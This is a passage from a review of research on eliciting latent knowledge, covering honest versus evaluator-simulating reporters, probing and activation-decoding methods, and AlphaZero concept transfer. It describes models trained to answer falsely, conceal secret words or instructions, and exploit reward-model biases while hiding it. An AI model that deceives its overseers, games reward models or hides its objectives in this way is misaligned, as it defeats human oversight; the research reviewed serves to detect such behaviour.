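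A variable is observable at a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and latent otherwise. The same variable can be latent for one person and observable for another. Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle when he saw the planet through a telescope in 1846, which the diagram would show as a new arrow into his decision. ELK concerns variables that are latent for whoever asks the questions. An AI can know more about these variables than the questioner even when both receive the same data. For example, a drone and its operator might get the same laser measurements, but only the drone can work out the shapes of nearby objects.

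A change in circumstances replaces the probability rule at one or more nodes. For example, the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". A "robustly capable" agent has the best possible policy under every such change. If its reward depends on the real wind and it learns that the gauge has jammed, it will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

### When correct feedback rewards honesty

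An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the value that the agent considers most probable:

honest answer = the value y with the highest P(Y = y | what the agent observes), in the agent's own model

A football referee who relies on assistants with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat one of their mistakes. That call is honest but not truthful. A referee who wrongly believes the assistants have taken bribes, and overrules them when they are right, also makes a call that is honest but not truthful.

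This definition covers only the agent's best guess. A predictor that gives the diamond a 51% chance of being safe would honestly answer "yes", just as it would at 99.9%, so the vault's owner would also need to know the probability.

Developers can reward honesty without reading an agent's beliefs if they can check its answers. Suppose a true answer earns 1 and a false one earns 0. The expected reward for an answer is then the probability that it is true, so the agent does best by giving the answer it considers most likely. If the agent puts the chance that the diamond is safe at 2%, its expected reward is 0.02 for "yes" and 0.98 for "no".

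Honest answers are always true under two further conditions. The agent's information must settle the question, and the agent must be capable enough to use it correctly. For the second condition, Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem by Richens and Everitt. They proved that in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every change of circumstances must have learned nearly the right probabilities. If the true answer has probability 1 and the agent's estimate is off by less than one half, the agent will consider that answer the most likely.

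The theorem requires that no single policy is best in all circumstances, and that the agent's decision doesn't affect its reward through changes to the world. It is a kind of convergence result, since any two agents this capable learn nearly the same relations between the variables. But it takes the list of variables as given, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis is about which variables a mind will form.

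### The impossibility result

In practice, the reward comes from an evaluator who may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues add a node for the evaluator's judgment and give the agent a reward of 1 when its answer matches that judgment. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can predict them, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

An agent gets more reward for predicting a labeler's mistake only when, given what the agent knows, the mistake is more likely than not. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or flawed, and the agent can see a kind of flaw that the engineer sometimes misses. If the engineer misses such flaws 60% of the time, the agent gets more reward on average by calling the code correct. If the rate is 40%, it gets more by reporting the flaw, even though many of the labels are wrong.

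The main theorem covers the more favourable case, in which every training label is right. A small version of the code example has three kinds of code: correct, obviously flawed and subtly flawed. The agent can recognise all three, but the engineer can't see subtle flaws. The training data contain only the first two kinds.

| Code | In training? | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
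|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | yes | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious flaw | yes | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Subtle flaw | no | correct | incorrect | correct |

Three kinds of code can be labeled "correct" or "incorrect" in eight ways, and only the two in the table earn full reward in training. On subtly flawed code, the honest agent is always right and the simulator is always wrong.

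The general proof works the same way:

1. Take two reward functions. One pays for the answer that is most probably true given the agent's information, and the other pays for matching the evaluator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same policies are best for both.
3. If the evaluator does make mistakes in some other circumstances, a policy that is best for matching the evaluator there will do badly at telling the truth.
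4. An agent that aims to match the evaluator everywhere is therefore optimal in training and dishonest elsewhere. A training method that might produce any optimal agent might produce this one.

Friedl and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent is still competent in the new circumstances, but it pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

The label "misgeneralisation" is slightly generous to the developers. They can't see the latent variable, so they actually reward the model for matching the evaluator. A model that simulates the evaluator keeps doing what earned that reward, while an honest model would stop matching the evaluator as soon as the evaluator made a mistake.

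The theorem assumes that the training method is "indifferent", meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any agent that is optimal in training. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption. Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as ruling out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, but such a strategy need not be indifferent, because two agents can earn the same reward while one is much easier for the learning algorithm to find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. The theorem also gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. It does show that correct labels alone cannot guarantee honesty, so developers need some further reason to expect it.

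### What a shared ontology changes

The result holds even though the AI and its developers use the same variables and each question clearly names one of them. In the code example, the engineer and the agent share the concept of correct code, and the engineer is wrong only because the flaw is too hard to see.

With a shared ontology, a complexity penalty might favour the direct translator, so the assumption of indifference could still fail. But if the simulator can read the owner's belief from the predictor, the penalty may not favour either reporter, in which case the theorem applies again.

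If developers could find the predictor's variable for the diamond, they could also compare the reporter's answers with it instead of relying on behaviour alone. In the diagram, this would add an arrow from the agent's belief to the evaluator, much as the telescope added one for Neptune. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability tools as future work. Shared concepts would make such a variable more likely to exist, but developers might still pick the variable for the owner's belief by mistake, because a network's neurons aren't labelled like the nodes in a diagram.

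### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to use an evaluation simulator. During training, each example comes with a description of the evaluator's weaknesses. After training, the developers describe an ideal evaluator instead and hope the model will answer accordingly.

In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. The model's prompt described s. When the prompt described an evaluator with s = 0, a value never used in training, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. Results differed greatly between runs, because the model learned to use the description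 in six of the nine runs but not in the other three.

In another experiment, the training data contained only politically slanted text, labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased text, the model then gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training on the same text. However, it had scored 82% before any training on this text, so the label may have brought back some of its earlier behaviour.

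Neither experiment overcomes the impossibility result. In the addition task, the honest answer already received more reward whenever s was below 1, so the model had been trained to give it. The vault's owner has no training cases in which an evaluator detects perfect tampering, so a model that reports the truth to an "ideal evaluator" could behave identically in training to one that reports what a somewhat more careful engineer would notice.

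### Training towards a posterior

Another option is to stop rewarding answers for satisfying an evaluator. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Scientist AI, a system that would learn to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed set of data. The data would separate facts that someone has measured, computed or proved from claims people have made. If the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards appears on a website, the system records only that the claim appeared there. Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable, which training requires the system to consider when explaining why someone made the claim.

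Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. But the objective that Bengio and colleagues describe has a single optimum, a predictor that matches the posterior on every question, including questions nobody can check. If training reached that optimum exactly, it would rule out at least one of any two predictors that gave different answers about the diamond.

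The ambiguity could return if the predictor treats the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" as true whenever a careful observer would believe it. Its probability for the sentence could then follow perfectly from the data and still mislead the owner. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the ordinary meaning instead, because one fact can explain measurements, deductions and many people's statements in different languages. A variable with a hidden, different meaning would compress this evidence less well.

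This is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The impossibility theorem holds whether or not variables are shared, but the case for Scientist AI depends on shared variables. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test, for example by comparing the system's answers about a fact with its answers about what people say. The assumption seems weakest for tampering, because the two meanings differ only when appearances would fool a careful observer. The data contain few records of such cases unless someone later discovers the deception.

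Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not fully solved ELK, because the network might have beliefs that it can't express in sentences. Real training would only approximate the posterior, and they specify how the data must be sorted but give no algorithm for sorting it.

### Extrapolating one step at a time

An argument about "automated ontology identification", posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2022, works in the opposite direction. It assumes that a guaranteed method exists and asks what would follow. There is a yes-or-no question with a right answer in every case under consideration, and an "easy set" of cases that people can recognise and answer perfectly. The method takes a finite number of labelled cases from the easy set, together with a suitable predictor, and finds a reporter that meets two conditions:

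- **Safety:** it never answers "yes" when the right answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
- **Generalisation:** it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

A predictor is suitable if some simple function of its internal values meets both conditions, so the method never has to find something that isn't there. The argument then applies the method repeatedly:

1. Use the method to find a reporter that answers "yes" in at least one new case.
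2. By the safety condition, that answer must be right. Add the case to the easy set as a correctly labelled example.
3. Train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data or on a different task, such as predicting the bottom half of each video frame from the top half.
4. Apply the method to the new predictor and the larger easy set, and keep all the reporters found so far. Answer "yes" if any of them does. No reporter ever gives a false "yes", so the group doesn't either.
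5. Continue for as long as suitable predictors can be found.

Suppose the diamond is safe in 1,000 of the possible cases, and people can label 100 of these. Each round adds at least one more, so 900 rounds are enough to cover the rest. The reporters would then answer "yes" whenever the diamond is safe and "no" otherwise, so repeating a method that only has to go one case beyond human knowledge would produce a perfect oracle.

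The argument's proponents consider its conclusion absurd and don't recommend the procedure. They think no method can meet both conditions using a finite set of narrow examples, because people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases partly according to what they value. Suppose an operation turns a pet dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog looks healthy but will starve, because it can't digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference to its owner. A method that extended both "healthy" and "diamond" correctly would seem to need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, although its training data contained only answers to factual questions. A method for deciding when to stop extrapolating would seem to need the same information.

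### Where the extra information comes from

One commenter answers that the information comes from the argument's own assumptions. Assuming a "true decision boundary" means assuming that our intuitions about diamonds already determine an answer in every case, however strange. The safety condition then guarantees that each step follows this boundary. The proponents reply that giving up the boundary, the safety condition or the generalisation condition would mean giving up automated ontology identification as they define it.

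But the boundary doesn't have to cover every case. The same commenter suggests letting the reporter answer "ambiguous" when someone has taken the diamond apart and reassembled it. The owner could still choose plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. Another commenter points out that the argument moves from questions with objective answers to cases where the question's meaning is in doubt. Narrow ELK excludes those cases, so the puzzle about values is much less serious for the vault than for a plan to make a dog "healthy".

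Even for clear questions, endless improvement doesn't guarantee a perfect reporter. Suppose the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. A reporter could improve by deleting one blank space from the end of a longer essay and trying again. Each round would solve a few more cases, but even after infinitely many rounds the reporter would have learned only to ignore blank spaces at the end. The proponents admit they haven't shown that their procedure reaches a perfect reporter.

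A realistic safety guarantee would also allow some errors, and these would accumulate. If each round has an independent 99% chance of adding only correct labels, the chance that all the labels are still correct is about 37% after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000. The proponents suggest training several reporters on different sensors and accepting a "yes" only when they all agree. This helps if the reporters' errors are independent, but not if they all make the same mistake.

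Several commenters object that repetition can't create information that wasn't in the original labels and assumptions. The proponents agree, but point out that the rounds might be steps in one long calculation from that information. The result depends on how much can be inferred from the original evidence.

We can infer little about new cases from labels alone. In the earlier example with the two-number state, four mappings fit both of the owner's labels. For each unlabelled state, at least one of those mappings gives "no", so a reporter that has to be safe under all four can't answer "yes" in any new case. The proponents worry that this reasoning would also rule out ordinary machine learning, since the labels on pictures of cats and dogs fit many other distinctions too. But ordinary machine learning doesn't come with a guarantee against a particular kind of mistake. It succeeds because the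 learning algorithm favours some distinctions over others, and because occasional errors are acceptable.

Natural abstraction could give a learner reason to favour some distinctions over others. One commenter considers a paragliding event where every pilot in the training data is either both licensed and experienced or neither. A learner could notice that the two traits always occur together and decline to judge an experienced pilot without a licence. It would also need to ignore accidental patterns, such as all the unqualified pilots being called John, Sarah or Kelly. The commenter suggests that it might do so if some concepts are more natural than others.

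For the vault, suppose that naturalness and the labels together leave only two candidates for the meaning of "yes": the diamond is there, or the owner would believe that it is. A cautious reporter could answer "yes" only when both are true. It would never approve a hidden theft, and it could approve many plans too complicated for the owner to label, but it would also reject some safe plans that look bad on camera. Repeating the procedure would not turn this reporter into an oracle, because both candidates fit every label the procedure adds, so the labels never rule out either one. The guarantee doesn't depend on identifying the right candidate, but it fails if the right one is missing from the list.

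## What do experiments with trained reporters show?

Friedl and colleagues proved that correct labels can't guarantee an honest reporter, but training might still tend to produce one. To test this, researchers need questions that a direct translator and a human simulator would answer differently, and they need to know which answer is right. But if the researchers know the answer, a simulator of a well-informed person could give it too. Some experiments avoid this problem by using questions that people answer badly, and others by planting a secret in a model. For any result, we should therefore ask whether a human simulator could have scored as well.

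### Searching for truth without labels

One early idea was to avoid human labels altogether, so that there would be no labeller to simulate. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and runs a language model on it twice, once with "Yes" added and once with "No". From each text's activations it subtracts the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the final word itself no longer stands out. A probe, which is a small function of the activations, then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss:

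loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is zero only if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five language models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was detecting information that the model's output no longer reflected. But the questions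 were about things like the topic of an article or whether a film review was positive, so a probe for "what an informed person would say" would have done just as well.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from other features that sort questions into two groups. For any rule h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The rule could give the correct answer to each question, or it could record whether the question has an even number of letters. The probe that training finds depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

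Their experiments supported this. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews, and used activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Many of the CCS probes then perfectly distinguished prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", while accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen opinion from Alice on each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion. Even when the prompt described only Alice's general position, almost half of the CCS probes learned Alice's view of texts about companies.

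Alice plays the same role here as the vault's owner. "Alice thinks it is positive" and "it is positive" both obey the rules of logic, so consistency checks can't separate them. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble telling a model's own knowledge from its simulation of someone else's.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" models to answer falsely in certain marked contexts, creating a test in which a model's output differs from its knowledge. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could still recover the right answers from the activations when the output was wrong. Researchers still use these models as a benchmark. For example, *MechELK* (2026) tests its method on 1,200 factual questions with quirky models.

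This is good evidence that teaching a model to say false things needn't erase the truth from its activations. It doesn't show whether the reporter tracks truth or human belief, though, because the researchers knew the answers. A reporter that predicted what a knowledgeable person would say if the marker were absent would also have passed. The model also learned the falsehoods after it already had the answers, which may make the two easier to separate than if it had learned them together.

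### Searching for coherent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, returned to the idea of doing without labels, on a larger scale. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, has a language model label a whole dataset so that the labels fit together. It gives each set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of log P(each label | its example and all the other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions

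The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. The second part rules out contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, occasionally accepting a worse score to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

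With Llama 3 models, this method did as well as training on correct labels at judging solutions to school mathematics problems and spotting common misconceptions. It did better than training on crowdworkers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. A model that simulated a competent person could have done well on all three tasks.

In another of their tests, however, each question contained two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task was to pick the man's. Five annotators got 60% right, while the unsupervised method got 80%, the same as training on correct labels. A reporter that imitated the annotators would have scored about 60%, so this is one of the few results that a simulator of the available people could not have matched. The annotators and the model shared the concept of a male author, but the model was better at using the clues in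 the writing.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to defeat their method. They asked which of two poems was better, and counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. Llama surely has a concept of the sun, but the question gave no hint of it, and the labels that fit together best reflected some other idea of a good poem. So the method may fail to elicit even a concept that the model and humans share if another concept fits the question more naturally.

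Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for this problem in more natural data. They tested CCS, several other probes and a less compute-intensive variant of Wen's method on Llama 3.1 models. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, all but one type of method followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

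In another of their tests, as in the vault, dangerous cases are rare. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, no method trained on these examples scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. This is a small success for the SmartVault recipe of training on easy cases and hoping the training carries over to hard ones. However, a security engineer could have labelled the commands, so a simulator of that engineer would also have passed.

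The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no objectively right answer, and every method they evaluated was about as confident on the political statements as on the mathematics problems.

### Describing the evaluator

In the addition experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, each prompt describes how much the evaluator likes agreement. The experiment also included control runs with shuffled descriptions. The model in those runs accepted wrong sums 47.6% of the time, about the same as the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (47.4%). Correctly matched descriptions more than halved this rate, so their content must have caused the drop.

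However, the sums used only one-digit numbers, so a simulator of any strict adult would get them all right. The experiment on political writing has a further weakness, because one Claude model wrote the training texts and a closely related one graded the results.

### Asking questions of activations

More recent systems are close to what Christiano and colleagues meant by a reporter, since they take a model's activations as input and answer in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of four language models to do this. Each fine-tuned copy, called an oracle, gets a prompt containing a question and placeholder symbols, and the researchers add the target model's activations at the placeholders. They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no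 questions about a text, and guessing the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had introduced one of the tests, a game based on Taboo in which a model gives hints about a secret word such as "moon" but never says it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the model's training data for the game. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another task, in which the model follows a coded instruction and conceals it, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

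A human simulator that saw only the prompt would have had no information about the secret in the Taboo game, so the oracle must have been reading the activations. But Cywiński and colleagues found that simpler methods with no access to activations can also extract such secrets. One that works well is to have the model continue a text that begins "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues' oracles matched or beat the best of these simpler methods on two of three tasks.

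The oracles also often guess wrongly, and they rarely express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people, gave the models a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked the oracles about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The open models got over 80% right when asked directly, though the facts may not have been clearly present in the activations that the oracles received. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that further fine-tuning can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, so its failure to report tampering would be weak evidence of safety.

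### Reading the text instead of the mind

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing for human simulation. It compares two decoders with a model that received the input text but no activations. The first decoder uses latent interpretation tuning, the method that activation oracles extend, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. The second, Patchscopes, inserts the activations into a copy of the target model without further training. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

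| Model | Text only | Latent interpretation tuning | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

Reading the text worked at least as well on average as reading the activations. A decoder could therefore succeed by inferring the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound. This strategy closely resembles human simulation, because it ignores whatever the target has concluded from the text. Li and colleagues showed that it is feasible. They trained one model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to another model, which answered most kinds of question about as well as latent interpretation tuning did.

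They next gave the target and the decoder different knowledge. When they taught the target facts about fictional people that went against the associations of their names, the decoders did badly, and their answers fitted those associations better than they fitted the facts. In the reverse experiment, only the decoder knew about the fictional people. A faithful decoder would have had nothing to report, but the one trained with latent interpretation tuning gave the answer it had learned for 12–45% of questions, depending on the topic. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each topic had at most ten possible answers. Even so, a vault owner whose decoder behaved like this might be told the decoder's beliefs instead of the predictor's.

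### Describing activations and rebuilding them

The decoders so far learn from questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that need. One model, V, turns an activation vector h into a few paragraphs of text, and another, R, turns the text back into a vector. Training minimises the average distance between the original and the reconstruction:

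loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Nobody has to label what h means, but the two models need a starting point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provided one by having Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess, from the text alone, what a language model would be thinking at the end of each. The autoencoder therefore begins by imitating an informed reader, and we need evidence that later training moves it beyond that.

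Several of their tests can't provide this evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all five of the tests they used to track progress in training. One of their most striking findings is that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations often mentioned being in a test when the model's own words did not. Such mentions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% in ordinary coding sessions. In 7 of those 10 evaluations, the model never voiced the suspicion. This finding has the same problem as the five tests, because a reader of the transcripts might suspect an artificial scenario whether or not the model did.

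In a further experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, and the descriptions mentioned tests more often in all six evaluations. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. A reporter that guessed from the prompt alone would not have responded to either change. This shows that the autoencoder can detect a suspicion of being tested that researchers have added, but it doesn't show that the unaltered model had one.

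Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also audited a model with a hidden objective. Other researchers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers in training. They had then taught it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it would put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly score such recipes higher. AI agents equipped with the autoencoder could discover the cause of this behavior without seeing any of the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. A simulator of an ordinary reader would have failed, because a reader couldn't infer the study from a recipe with chocolate in it. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the autoencoder from a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on the documents about the study. Like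 Li's decoders, the autoencoder may have drawn partly on this earlier training.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested for information that a model uses but can't state well: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen3 8B had to identify these either from the text or from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations. It did better with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 wordings of the question. A simulator that read no better than Qwen would therefore have scored lower than the autoencoder. Part of the gain may come from the autoencoder's extra training, and a fairer comparison would give similar training to a model that reads the text.

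Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen's descriptions from the text alone. The researchers could therefore have used a better reader instead of the reporter. The owner of the vault can't do this if the predictor is already the most capable system available.

### Useful descriptions that aren't reliable

An autoencoder can rebuild an activation from a description that isn't true. Bazzani and Mossing found that the autoencoder improved on all their tests during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, its descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems, even though its reconstructions kept improving. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour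 but also added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for capturing the whole range of activations that would fit it. This slowed the growth of unsupported details and kept the gain in usefulness.

Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy, using another language model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague. The remedy also has the original difficulty of ELK, because the judging model can check whether a text mentions a king but not whether the model was thinking about one. The reward therefore covers only claims that a reader could verify.

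*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) separates two uses of a description. The first is identifying which activation it came from, and the true account beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The second is telling a true account of one activation from a fluent false one. When the rival account changed one, two or four claims, the true one won only 56–64% of the time (guessing would give 50%). In the vault example, the description would clearly belong to this particular plan but would hardly help to decide whether the diamond is still there.

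Reporters also do worse outside tests with planted secrets. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests how well predictors can tell whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three predictors with access to activation-based tools did no better than one that read only the transcript, for either of the two models in the main experiment. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped with models fine-tuned to have one narrow peculiarity. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

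### Why the questions are nearly always about shared concepts

Researchers need correct answers to score a reporter, and they can write these only for concepts that people have. Nearly all the experiments therefore test reporters on things like sums, currencies, film reviews or a secret word such as "moon". A model trained on human writing should have these concepts whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Success therefore shows only that a reporter can sometimes find a concept that the model almost certainly has. It is little evidence of whether a reporter could find a variable that no person would recognise.

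Another of Li and colleagues' experiments comes closest to testing an unshared concept. They taught the target model about fictional people who liked invented foods and came from invented countries. Both decoders, which had not been trained on the invented names, scored zero on every topic. After Li and colleagues taught the decoder about the same imaginary world, it answered 15–33% of questions correctly with latent interpretation tuning. This suggests that a decoder has trouble expressing what it doesn't already know, even when the target model knows it. The analogy to unshared concepts is imperfect, though, because an invented food is still a food, and the decoder may only have lacked a word for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. They give the example of a model with a planted backdoor, which may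 be unable to state what triggers it even when other tools can detect the trigger.

For narrow ELK, which asks only about things like diamonds, the most informative tests use concepts that people have but judge badly, such as the gender or native language of a blog post's author. These tests show that training can recover more than the available people know. But nobody wrote the blog posts to fool the annotators. The vault's search selects plans because they look good to the owner, so the owner's mistakes would be systematic, and a capable predictor could forecast them. An experiment closer to the vault case would train a reporter on labels from people who can be fooled in a predictable way, leave every successful deception out of the training data, and use hidden records to score the reporter's answers on those deceptions.

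## What can be done about concepts that have no human counterpart?

If the vault's predictor relies on a variable that no person has a concept for, no ordinary word will express it. The owner can either learn the concept or settle for a report of how the variable affects familiar things like the diamond.

People could learn some unfamiliar concepts from a few examples, much as someone from the tropics can learn about snow. Others might be impossible to learn in practice because they require more memory, time or money than anyone has. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) leaves open whether people can understand a neural network's non-human concepts even in principle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that researchers have done little to identify concepts that are important to how a model works but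 don't fit human categories.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that there must be far more possible concepts than descriptions. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so we could in principle list them all, but no list could contain every way of dividing up a continuous space of internal states. However, the points on a ruler also outnumber the possible descriptions, and nearly all of these ways of dividing up the space would be useless to any mind. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use concepts that people can't express.

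They also make the more practical point that identifying a variable is different from understanding it. Researchers might locate a variable, measure when it is active and change it to see what happens, and still be unable to say what it represents.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good subject for studying concepts that people lack, because programs play far better than people and centuries of chess writing record the concepts people have. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the program's network nevertheless encodes many human chess concepts, which is some evidence that AI and human concepts converge.

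Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains why it prefers one continuation to another, and looked for a vector v that satisfies:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activations at step t of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activations at the same step of a worse one. The product v · z is a weighted sum of the activations, which measures how strongly the concept is present. Many vectors can satisfy the condition, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used only positions where a clearly stronger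 version of AlphaZero disagreed with a weaker one about the best move.

They then filtered the results twice. To check that a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. To check that a concept was new, they compared the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on human games. They kept a concept only if patterns in the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than patterns in those from human games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 20 out of every 1,000. Some of the rejected concepts were already familiar and some applied to only one position, so rejection doesn't mean that people couldn't have learned a concept.

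Four grandmasters took part in the human study: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives these results:

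| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

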